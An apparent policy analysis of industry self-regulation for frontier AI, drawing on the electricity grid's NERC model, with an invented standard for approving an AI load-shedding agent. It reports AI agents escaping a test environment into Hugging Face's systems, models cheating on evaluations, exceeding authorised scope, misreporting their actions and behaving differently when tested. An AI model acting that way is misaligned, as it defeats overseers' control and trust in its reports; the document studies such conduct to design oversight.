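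California has put some of these ideas into law. In autumn 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models and systems. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Under the April draft of SB 813, a state commission would license the verifiers, and companies that passed could receive benefits in liability cases. Thomas criticised that draft because participation was voluntary and AI companies had no direct role in setting the standards. People who worry about the industry's influence might see the companies' lack of a direct role as an advantage.

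On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit how AI is used to design its successors. These are proposals for new state law, so companies do not have to follow them yet. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

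In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues measure enforcement by how far it changes a company's costs and benefits. The accord and the planned Authority depend mostly on reputation to do this, whereas a regulatory market could keep a developer's product off the market.

### The plans compared

The table includes NERC for comparison. "Open" means that the plan, as its supporters have described it, leaves the point undecided.

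| Plan | Binding? | Who writes the rules | Who can overrule them | Who audits | Sanction | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | Yes | NERC, with an industry vote | FERC, which can reject but not rewrite | Regional Entities | Fines and orders | Remedial action schemes |
| Covino's grid model | Yes | Industry body | Government agency | Industry body | Open | Open |
| Thomas's design | Yes | Industry body | Supervisor, which can write its own | The body's examiners | Extra tests, fines, suspension | Frontier models |
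| Google, Hassabis and Bessent plans | Yes | Body modelled on FINRA | Federal supervisor | Open | Open | Frontier models |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No | The companies' body | No government agency | Outside auditors, perhaps also the body | None announced | Open |
| White House accord | No | Each company, with shared standards later | No government agency | Internal team and outside auditor | None | Nothing |
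| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | Yes | Congress and the agency | Courts | Open | Open | Open |
| Regulatory market | Yes | Government's expert group | Government | Licensed auditors | No deployment | Models |
| Private governance | No | Certified private bodies | Government, by withdrawing the certificate | Private bodies | Loss of legal protection | The private bodies |
| SB 813, April draft | No | State commission | State legislature | Licensed verifiers | No liability benefits | The verifiers |
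| California's November proposals | Yes, if enacted | State | State legislature and courts | Independent testers | Shutdown in an emergency | Open |

### From a model's release to its use on the grid

Suppose a utility wants an AI system to change the output of four power plants by up to 50 megawatts each without asking an operator. Under Thomas's design, the developer would have to pass the safety evaluations before releasing the model. He wants the body to address threats from autonomous AI behaviour, among other dangers, so the evaluations might test whether the model ignores instructions or tries to avoid being switched off. They would not cover the plants, the lines between them or the 50-megawatt limit. The body also could not tell the utility to lower the limit, because the utility would not be a member.

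The utility might have duties of its own if it used an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Thomas would allow such models from abroad only if the supervisor had cleared them, and would require the deployer to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. That declaration would cover only changes to the model, so a utility could make it truthfully and still connect the model to too many power plants.

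The accord comes closer to addressing AI autonomy, because its signatories must keep their models from gaining access to technical systems in unexpected ways. If a model broke into a utility's network during a test, its developer's controls would have failed. But the accord would not limit what an AI system did at power plants a utility had given it access to, because the utility would expect the system to use that access.

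If a state ordered a model's immediate shutdown during a heatwave, a utility that relied on the model to keep a power line within its limits could lose that protection. The utility would need operators or simpler automatic equipment ready to take over. The regulator might know about the model but not which utilities depended on it.

California's new laws may offer a way to examine how AI is used, because they cover AI systems as well as models. A verifier with engineers who understood the grid could in principle assess the whole control-room application, including its limits and its connections to equipment. Private governance would also allow a small body dealing only with AI in power systems. Thomas's doubt about peer pressure in small bodies might matter less there, because a utility whose AI system overloads a line can cut off its neighbours' customers as well as its own.

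## Do the conditions that support self-regulation of the grid hold for AI developers?

Self-regulation suited the grid fairly well for decades because one utility's failure could black out its neighbours, engineers largely agreed on how to prevent that, and customers paid for the precautions. AI developers also suffer to some extent from each other's accidents, and they know their technology better than any regulator does. But they compete directly for customers, nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model is safe, and new models appear faster than NERC has ever put a rule into force. A government supervisor with strong powers could make up for some of these differences if it employed enough experts.

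### Three conditions, and how the grid lost them

Macey and colleagues take from the legal literature three conditions under which an industry can regulate itself well. Its members must know much more about the technology than outsiders do. They must have a reason to police one another fairly. And their interests must match the public's, or someone must be able to hold the members to account when those interests diverge.

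Companies police one another most readily in a small, fairly uniform and closely connected industry, where one company's poor performance harms all the others. In a large and varied industry, a company can more easily ignore the common rules, and a powerful group can write rules that mainly burden its competitors.

The old utilities fitted this description. Rick Sergel, a former president of NERC, defended self-regulation by saying that the grid was "only as strong as its weakest link", so every owner wanted its neighbours to take reliability seriously. Macey and colleagues accept that much of this was true in the era of regulated monopolies, but suspect that responsibility was never as clear as utilities claimed when they lobbied against federal control.

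They argue that all three conditions have since weakened. Expertise has weakened least, but NERC's members know most about keeping large conventional plants running, and less about batteries, flexible demand and a grid that depends on wind and sun. NERC also relies on the companies it regulates for most of its data and modelling, and many of those companies own conventional plants.

Competition weakened the electricity industry's incentive to police itself fairly. By 2022, independent producers, which can lose business if they spend more on reliability, generated 46.9% of US electricity. Established utilities often see these producers as a threat, so they have a financial reason to leave unhelpful standards in place. Large utilities also have leading roles in NERC, the Regional Entities and the organisations that run regional grids, so outsiders struggle to tell who is responsible for a decision.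 After the 2021 blackout in Texas and neighbouring states, gas companies, generators, utilities and public officials blamed one another.

As for the public interest, dozens of states and, when the article appeared in 2024, the federal government wanted to replace fossil fuels quickly. Macey and colleagues think NERC concentrated instead on keeping enough conventional capacity, and that other bodies then cited its outdated standards to justify favouring fossil-fuel plants. NERC's chief executive told the Senate in 2023 that conventional plants were retiring too fast, but Macey and colleagues argue that the retirements are not premature and that NERC is introducing new rules too late.

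This last argument persuades only readers who think NERC should serve climate policy as well as reliability. Someone who thinks NERC's sole job is reliability could see the same warnings as part of that job. The long wait for a winter standard is better evidence of inertia because it does not depend on anyone's view of climate policy.

Macey and colleagues would keep NERC as a technical body within a largely public system, partly because FERC has trouble hiring engineers. They would change who sits on NERC's board and who votes, revise the rule that FERC must defer to NERC's expertise, and give FERC authority over more of the decisions that affect reliability.

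### The defence of the grid model

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, by two FERC lawyers giving their own views and not the agency's, argues that NERC's regime adapted over twenty years, moving from rigid rules towards flexible ones based on risk, while FERC kept meaningful oversight. In this account, FERC accepted new methods when they promised a concrete gain in reliability, and resisted when they would have kept it from seeing what NERC and the regions were doing. The paper cites the extension of NERC's authority to smaller solar, wind and battery plants as one example of the model adjusting to new technology.

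The grid's history also suggests that an industry can still regulate itself after its companies begin to compete. In 1997 a panel set up by NERC gave competition as the reason to create a body with enforceable rules, and NERC borrowed heavily from the securities industry in designing it. Companies that could no longer trust each other to follow voluntary rules still agreed to support a draft law that would bind them all. The coalition behind it included associations of investor-owned utilities, city-owned utilities, cooperatives, independent power suppliers and large industrial customers, as well as the energy trader Enron.

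Congress eventually enacted the industry's text almost word for word. Anyone who worries about industry control could fairly point to that as well.

Both articles accept that voluntary compliance could not survive competition. They disagree about whether FERC has enough control over NERC under the mandatory system that replaced it, though FERC lawyers who praise FERC's oversight are judging their own institution. Events since 2024 partly support both views. NERC finished its inverter ride-through standard and wrote rules for data centres, which suggests that the model can deal with new technology, but in both cases it was working to a deadline from FERC.

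### When one company's accident hurts them all

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry whose members have to care about each other's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators feared that another failure anywhere would destroy public confidence in all of them. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), written by a member of INPO's advisory board, credits the institute with making plants safer and more profitable. Macey and colleagues cite a study that called the companies "hostages of each other", but they add that nuclear power and finance often fall short of the ideal.

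One AI developer's model or mistake can evidently cause trouble for its rivals, though AI developers are less exposed to one another than grid operators are. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's newest models, and the White House then pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Later that summer OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by calling on the whole industry to slow down and to let independent evaluators work inside the companies.

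But this connection is weaker than the physical one between utilities. When one developer's model misbehaves, other developers may even gain customers, since their own models keep working. They suffer only if the public or the government turns against the whole industry. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI lasted only weeks.

The *Los Angeles Times* article says perhaps AI's biggest problem is that the government seems unable to make a credible threat. Yet 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows, according to Lawfare. A Cato Institute article on the White House accord warns instead that the government's powers under it have no clear limits. The Federal Trade Commission might sue a company for breaking its public promise, or officials might block its product with export controls. The two concerns are compatible, because a company may fear the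 government and still not know which precautions would keep it out of trouble.

INPO also does only part of a regulator's job. It helps companies learn about risks, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, licenses the plants and punishes violations. An AI version of INPO would have no equivalent agency to license developers and punish violations.

Peer reviews would also be harder to staff. In 1979 most nuclear plants belonged to utilities with their own territories, so an engineer who inspected another company's reactor learned little that could help their employer win that company's customers. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic's training methods might learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete. The *Los Angeles Times* article predicts that few AI companies would lend key employees for this reason, and suggests paying independent engineers enough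 to attract them to the work instead.

### Rivals under one regulator

FINRA is a closer comparison in this respect because its members compete with one another. Honest brokers have some interest in catching dishonest ones, who damage the trade's reputation. But FINRA does not have to rely on that interest, because it can expel dishonest brokers.

FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. By Macey and colleagues' criteria, the small number is an advantage, because a few similar companies can agree on rules and notice when one breaks them. But each company can also influence the rules much more than an ordinary brokerage can influence FINRA's.

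A small group of direct competitors may also break antitrust law by agreeing on how to behave. Two utilities in separate territories can agree on how far to keep trees from their lines without reducing their customers' choices, but if two AI developers agree to hold back their new models for three months, their customers have to wait, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favours self-regulation, calls antitrust the main legal constraint on it. Its proposed remedies include open procedures and strict limits on the information that companies share. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety work from antitrust law.

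Developers also cannot recover the cost of caution from their customers as a monopoly utility can, because those customers can leave. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, adds that the returns on AI investment have not yet justified the cash spent on each round of training, which gives developers another reason to release models quickly.

A compulsory rule can reduce this pressure. In a hypothetical example, two developers each expect a new model to earn $10 million a day, and a thorough safety test takes 20 days. If only one of them runs the test, it gives up $200 million and perhaps permanently loses customers to the other. If the rule requires both to run it, both start earning 20 days later, but neither gains an advantage over the other.

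The rule protects developers less well against those outside its reach. Thomas would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the industry body had certified it, but he admits that determined individuals would still get access. He expects the rule to work better for businesses, which account for most use. His proposed levy on computing power would pay for the regulator, but each developer would still bear the cost of its own tests and delays.

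### Knowledge that outsiders can check

Grid engineers can calculate whether the remaining lines could carry the load if one line failed, and another engineer with the same data can repeat the calculation. Engineers can also measure actual performance, as NERC does when it calculates the rate of relay misoperations. Calculating a similar rate for AI agents would require a shared definition of failure and a count of the tasks agents attempted.

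AI has much less of this common ground. Three policy researchers wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top scores on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. And if a system changes the day after it is certified, the certificate may no longer describe it.

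Measurement is imperfect on the grid too, because large blackouts are too rare to show whether the standards prevent them. But grid engineers know how overloaded lines and untrimmed trees lead to blackouts, so it makes sense to count those hazards. Researchers cannot yet say with the same confidence which test results predict a harmful act by an AI agent.

AI easily meets one of the conditions set by Macey and colleagues, because developers have a very large advantage in knowledge. Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

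That strengthens the case for an industry body but weakens the case for having a government agency supervise it, because an agency without such people can't tell a demanding standard from a weak one. FERC has a milder form of this problem, since its engineers can check a grid study without owning a grid, while an AI evaluator needs the model itself and a good deal of computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies currently grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. A law could guarantee access, but training more evaluators would take years.

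Secrecy would make outside checks even harder. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive. FERC and NERC keep cybersecurity penalties confidential for a similar reason.

### The pace of rules and the pace of models

Supporters of an industry body often argue that it would act quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) contrasts the speed of frontier AI with that of federal rulemaking. An article in City Journal quotes the legal scholar Gavoor, who complains that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline".

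NERC is poor evidence for the claim. Even its first physical security standard took 19 months to come into force, and the ride-through standard took 35. Anthropic, by comparison, had recently decided to withhold a model called Mythos because of its hacking skills when Hatheway wrote in early May 2026, and by June, roughly two months after that decision, it had released Fable 5. A developer that released a model every two months would release nine in 19 months and 17 in 35.

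The comparison exaggerates the problem for rules that don't depend on a particular model. Utilities don't need a new standard each time they buy a different brand of relay. A duty to keep AI agents inside their test environments could stay useful through many generations of models, whereas a fixed list of hacking tests might be out of date within months.

An AI body could also avoid some of NERC's delays, because a developer can usually change a software test faster than a utility can rebuild a substation. Google's plan allows up to 30 days, half of a two-month cycle, to examine a model before release. That would be enough only if the examiners already had good tests and knew how to interpret them.

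### Who would control the regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, worries that policymakers might lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

Other critics share the concern. Ramos argues that an industry-run body would give companies too much influence over its work and funding, and that companies selling a product should not alone decide how much risk society accepts. In *Slippery slop*, Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, recalls Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018. She thinks they served mainly to hold off government scrutiny, and notes that later trials revealed that the company had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers. She wants prosecutors to use existing law and Congress to require tests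 of advanced systems. Because Meta acted alone and had no supervisor, her example is stronger evidence against voluntary plans such as the companies' Standards Authority than against a body like FINRA.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns that even when public members outnumber industry members on a board, they may acquire interests that move them away from the public's priorities.

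FINRA is loosening some controls. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA is moving certain firms from four-year to six-year examination cycles and settling more systemic problems informally. FINRA also hired two outside reviewers with industry ties to look at its enforcement. The changes could be a sign of regulatory capture or a sensible way to concentrate on risky firms. NERC made similar changes for minor breaches, but FERC stopped it from going further.

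The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to copying FINRA because it expects the government to end up in charge. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges mostly to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then head of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The exchanges' rules proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change them and to enforce the law directly. Cato concedes that some of this was justified, because a private body that can shut a company out of its market should not act unchecked. But each new check brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

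FERC has not absorbed NERC in this way, since the law prevents it from writing standards. But it now sets more of NERC's agenda through orders and deadlines, as the data-centre rules show. The drift that Cato describes is therefore visible on the grid too, although there it has tended to speed up NERC's work.

Cato also thinks that one body should not write the tests, inspect the companies, judge disputes and impose penalties. It proposes that Congress charter several specialised bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. For example, a cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a body for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. An agency would either issue fines and orders to withhold a model itself or promptly review those issued by the bodies. The Cato Institute article acknowledges that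 developers could seek out the most lenient body, a risk the minimum standards are meant to limit.

### How good are the replies?

Thomas thinks careful design can prevent capture, mainly by giving the board an independent majority. NERC's record suggests that this is not enough, since its trustees were independent throughout the twelve years in which power plants had no binding winter standard. But an independent majority would offer more protection in Thomas's design, because his board could adopt text that the industry had not already approved.

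He also argues that developers want to see their rivals inspected. A rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one will usually benefit from its enforcement. Suppose a rule on protecting models from theft would cost developer A $10 million and developer B $50 million. A would have good reason to report B for ignoring it. But A might also lobby for a rule with little safety value because it hurts B more, much as power marketers accused utilities of doing through NERC in 1997. And if a rule would cost both companies $50 million and win neither any customers, both might prefer to drop it. Rivalry therefore helps most with enforcing existing rules and least with new rules that every developer dislikes.

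For those, Thomas relies on the supervisor's power to write and enforce its own rule. This is his best answer, because it doesn't require the industry's goodwill. But the supervisor must be willing to act, and FERC wasn't on winter standards after 2011. Thomas himself expects the supervisor's attitude to change with the party in power, now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

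His answer on funding is weaker because Google, which would have to pay the levy on computing power, also develops frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further, proposing that no AI company fund decisions about what counts as safe, though companies could still pay for shared testing equipment.

### What a good design could supply

| Condition | On the grid | Among AI developers | What could help |
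|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads to every member | Yes, through shared lines | Partly, through the reaction of the public and government | Clear penalties that companies can expect |
| Agreed engineering knowledge | Yes for conventional plants, less for newer ones | Not yet | Research on testing that the industry does not fund |
| Measurable outcomes | Yes for relays and trees, not for rare blackouts | Few | Common definitions and compulsory incident reports |
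| Costs recoverable from customers | Yes for monopoly utilities, no for independent generators | No | The same duties for all competitors |
| Weak rivalry | Until the 1990s | No | Compulsory membership and an antitrust exception for safety |
| Stable technology | For most of NERC's history | No | Lasting duties, with tests that staff can update quickly |
| A supervisor able to judge the rules | Mostly | Not yet | Guaranteed access to models and pay that attracts experts |

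Congress could require membership, equal duties and access to models by law. Valid tests and experienced evaluators will take longer to develop, and until they exist even a well-designed body may approve a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. Any AI regulator, including a new federal agency, would face this problem, but it is more serious for a supervised industry body because the supervisor has to notice when companies' expert advice happens to suit their interests.

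Several of the conditions that AI developers lack hold for utilities that want to use AI in their control rooms. One utility's mistake can spread to others along shared lines, many utilities can recover the cost of precautions from customers, and they seldom win business from each other by running their control rooms less carefully. They therefore have better reasons to police each other's use of AI than developers have to police each other's models. But they lack knowledge of the models and would have to get it from developers or independent evaluators. If Congress followed Cato's suggestion and put each specialised body under the agency that already has expertise in its field, a body for AI on the grid would probably answer to FERC.

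## What would a standard for approving AI autonomy have to specify?

A standard for approving AI autonomy would have to specify what an AI system may do without asking, who can stop it, what records the utility must keep and when the approval lapses. Auditors could check most of this with methods they already use. But nobody can yet reliably measure whether the system will judge emergencies well and stay within its limits, so for now approval would have to depend mainly on limits that hold even if the system misbehaves.

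### An invented standard

NERC has no standard for approving AI autonomy, so this example and its figures are invented. A utility wants an AI agent in its transmission control centre to shed load when the lines into a city are overloaded. The agent reads line flows, weather forecasts and outage reports, then decides when to act and which customers to cut off. It may cut off up to 100 megawatts, enough to power tens of thousands of homes, without asking. Beyond that, it needs the control-room operator's approval.

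The standard would apply to any transmission operator that lets an AI agent shed load without a person approving each cut, and to that operator's Reliability Coordinator. It would not bind the agent's developer, because NERC has no authority over suppliers.

| Line | Requirement | Measure | Evidence | Review interval | Risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Limits | Get the Reliability Coordinator's approval for a list of local lines the agent may disconnect, a cap of 100 MW in any 30 minutes, and the conditions for acting | Approval came before the agent's first action | Approval letter, list, grid studies | 12 months | High |
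| R2 Barrier | Block all other commands with equipment the agent cannot change | The barrier stops every forbidden test command | Settings, test results | 6 months | High |
| R3 Override | Enable a certified operator to stop the agent within 10 seconds | Operators on every shift succeed in a drill | Drill records | 3 months | High |
| R4 Logs | Record the agent's inputs, outputs and commands under an identity no one else uses | Sampled days have no gaps | Logs from the past three years | 12 months | Medium |
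| R5 Incidents | Report needless cuts, forbidden commands and failed overrides within 24 hours | Reports match the logs | Reports, logs | After each event | Medium |
| R6 Judgement | Show that the agent sheds load only when necessary and does not try to exceed its limits | Fewer than one error in 1,000 decisions | Test results | 12 months | High |
| R7 Changes | Get fresh approval before using a changed agent | The version in use is the approved one | Version records | After each change | High |

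Each line also needs severity levels, such as these for three of them.

| Line | Lower | Moderate | High | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 Override | Drill up to 10 days late | 11 to 30 days late | More than 30 days late | No drill, or the override failed |
| R5 Incidents | Report up to 24 hours late | Up to 48 hours late | Up to 72 hours late | Later still, or no report |
| R6 Judgement | 1 to 2 errors per 1,000 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |

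### What auditors could check today

For R1, engineers can calculate what would happen if the agent cut off 100 megawatts by mistake, much as they do when reviewing a remedial action scheme. Auditors can also check that the list leaves out hospitals and the gas facilities that supply power plants. A low cap makes mistakes tolerable but also limits the benefit. In 2003 FirstEnergy would have had to shed 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, fifteen times this agent's cap.

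The conditions under which the agent may act are harder to specify, because the more freedom the utility gives the agent, the less an auditor can settle from records. If the agent may shed load only when a named line has exceeded its emergency rating for 60 seconds, an auditor can compare each action with the logs, but the agent does little that a remedial action scheme could not do. If it may act "when necessary to prevent an overload", it can use its judgement, but the auditor has to argue over whether each action was necessary.

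R2 is the most useful line because it does not depend on how the model behaves. A technician can send forbidden commands to the barrier and see whether it stops them. The test should include attempts to get around the barrier, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment in the summer of 2026.

An operator can demonstrate the override in R3, but a breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so the override would usually come too late to stop the agent's first mistake and could only prevent later ones. The drill should therefore also test whether operators can restore power to customers and run the area without the agent. Operators who rarely do this work may lose the skill.

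R4 and R5 need ordinary records, but auditors should compare the agent's account with the breakers' records, because the account may be incomplete. After each cut, engineers can rerun the event in a simulator to see whether the line would have overloaded without the cut. Their answer may depend on assumptions about demand, but other engineers can check those.

### The line that auditors could not check

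R6 is less precise than the others because it does not define a decision. If each check counts as one, an agent that checks the grid once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, and an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 526 needless power cuts. Even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about five, so if the area has only two real emergencies a year, most of the agent's cuts would be mistakes.

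The utility could measure this kind of mistake without harming anyone by running the agent for a year with no connection to the breakers and counting how often it would have cut off customers needlessly.

The rate of missed emergencies is much harder to measure because real emergencies are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an agent mishandles fewer than one emergency in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. A utility with two emergencies a year would need 1,500 years to collect that many. If 100 such utilities used the same agent and pooled their results, it would still take 15 years, and the agent would have to stay unchanged throughout.

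A simulator can produce 3,000 emergencies quickly, but engineers have to think of them first. The August 2003 blackout involved an alarm system that failed without alerting operators, power lines that touched trees, and an analyst who was at lunch. An agent that passed every simulated case could still fail when faced with a combination that nobody had included.

### What the best-known measurements can and cannot show

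METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely used measure of their abilities called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone.

A control room needs far better than 50% reliability. METR does not publish a time horizon at 99% reliability, because that would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. According to METR (2026), its main test set had 228 tasks in January, and only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. If an agent completed all 31, and they were a random sample of such tasks, its true failure rate on them could still be as high as about 9%.

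In May 2026 METR warned that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The next month it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or breaking their rules. METR (2026) calculated three time horizons for the model, depending on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
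|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how evaluators treat rule-breaking, which is what a utility would most need to know about. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate measured in one test may not hold in a control room with different instructions.

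Results also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's report on that work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

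Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. If he is right, a utility should give more weight to a trial in its own control room than to any published score.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Time horizons measure ability, but approval also depends on whether a model stays within its authorised scope, which developers have begun to test directly. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. The company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

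The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and on 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done, and that it sometimes pushed ahead without permission and reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

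The decision is evidence that a developer can tell when one version behaves worse than the last. Showing that a version is safe enough for a particular job is harder, because it would require an agreed threshold and realistic tests. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as acceptable, so a utility would have had to trust the company's result.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. But it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. METR had warned in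 June that if future models misbehaved much less in tests, they might simply have learned to avoid detection.

For now, R6 would have to become a testing requirement. The utility would run the agent through an agreed set of simulated emergencies, report every error to the Reliability Coordinator and repeat the tests each year. An auditor can verify all of that. The cap could start at 20 megawatts and rise as the agent built up a record, although a good record in mild conditions is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a rare emergency.

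### Grading and certifying autonomy

Several researchers have proposed grading an agent's autonomy so that regulators can match oversight to the grade. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that, without grades, rules may treat very different agents alike and be too strict for some and too lax for others. It also finds that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy.

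Existing scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes scales based on the tasks an agent can perform, on the agent's role and on the user's role. On a task-based scale, the load-shedding agent might get the lowest grade because it performs only one automated task. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it would be at the second-highest level, "approver", because it consults the operator only for approval to exceed its cap. Neither grade depends on how many customers the agent can cut off.

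Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would each state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent will not act above that level. The issuer, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would first run its own private tests.

They also propose testing an agent's level of autonomy by how much help it needs. Evaluators first run the agent without any help from a user. If it reaches a set success rate, they place it at the highest level. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who gives advice, and so on until it succeeds.

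This would work for an agent that really stops and waits for approval, because it could not finish its tasks alone. But the test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, and a utility also has to know whether the agent will stay within its limits when breaking them would be easier. A certificate could therefore support an application under R1, but the Reliability Coordinator would still have to set the cap and check the barrier. Feng and colleagues call the evaluation of autonomy a missing piece.

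### What European law and international guidance ask

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of the electricity supply. The load-shedding agent would probably qualify, since its purpose is to protect the lines. The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer.

The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and let a person stop it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign trained people to oversee it. If the system causes a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider and the authorities.

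These duties, which did not yet apply in December 2026, overlap with R3, R4 and R5. But the Act does not require a grid authority to approve a cap for each control room. For this category of system, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure, so it does not resolve the question that makes R6 difficult.

Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes, in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure to:

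- consider whether established technology would do the job before choosing AI;
- test the system away from live equipment first, if possible with real hardware attached;
- limit active control by AI without a person involved;
- log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own;
- set thresholds at which control returns to ordinary automation or to people.

The agencies also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. A utility that built the load-shedding agent on a language model would go against their advice, even with a cap and a barrier. The agencies are less categorical about other kinds of machine learning.

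The guidance favours designs that send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it a permanent way back in. That suits an AI system that gives advice, but one that opens breakers has to send commands into the network. The guidance is also voluntary, so a regulator would have to turn it into requirements like those above before it could penalise a utility for not following them.

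### Approving the model, the use or both

The agent needs approval for both the model and its use because the two reviews catch different risks, and each approver should rule only on what it can check. The model's approver would report whether the model hides its actions, exceeds its instructions or behaves differently in tests, and how uncertain those findings are. The Reliability Coordinator would use the report when setting the cap. It might allow 100 megawatts for a model with a good report and 20 for one with a doubtful report, and require a person to approve every action by a model that nobody outside the developer had tested.

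Whoever approves an AI model would need a legal right to test it and publish the findings. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it also says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

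If only one approval is available, as on the grid today, approving the use is more valuable than approving the model. The cap, barrier and override limit the damage from any model, including one whose tests missed a fault.

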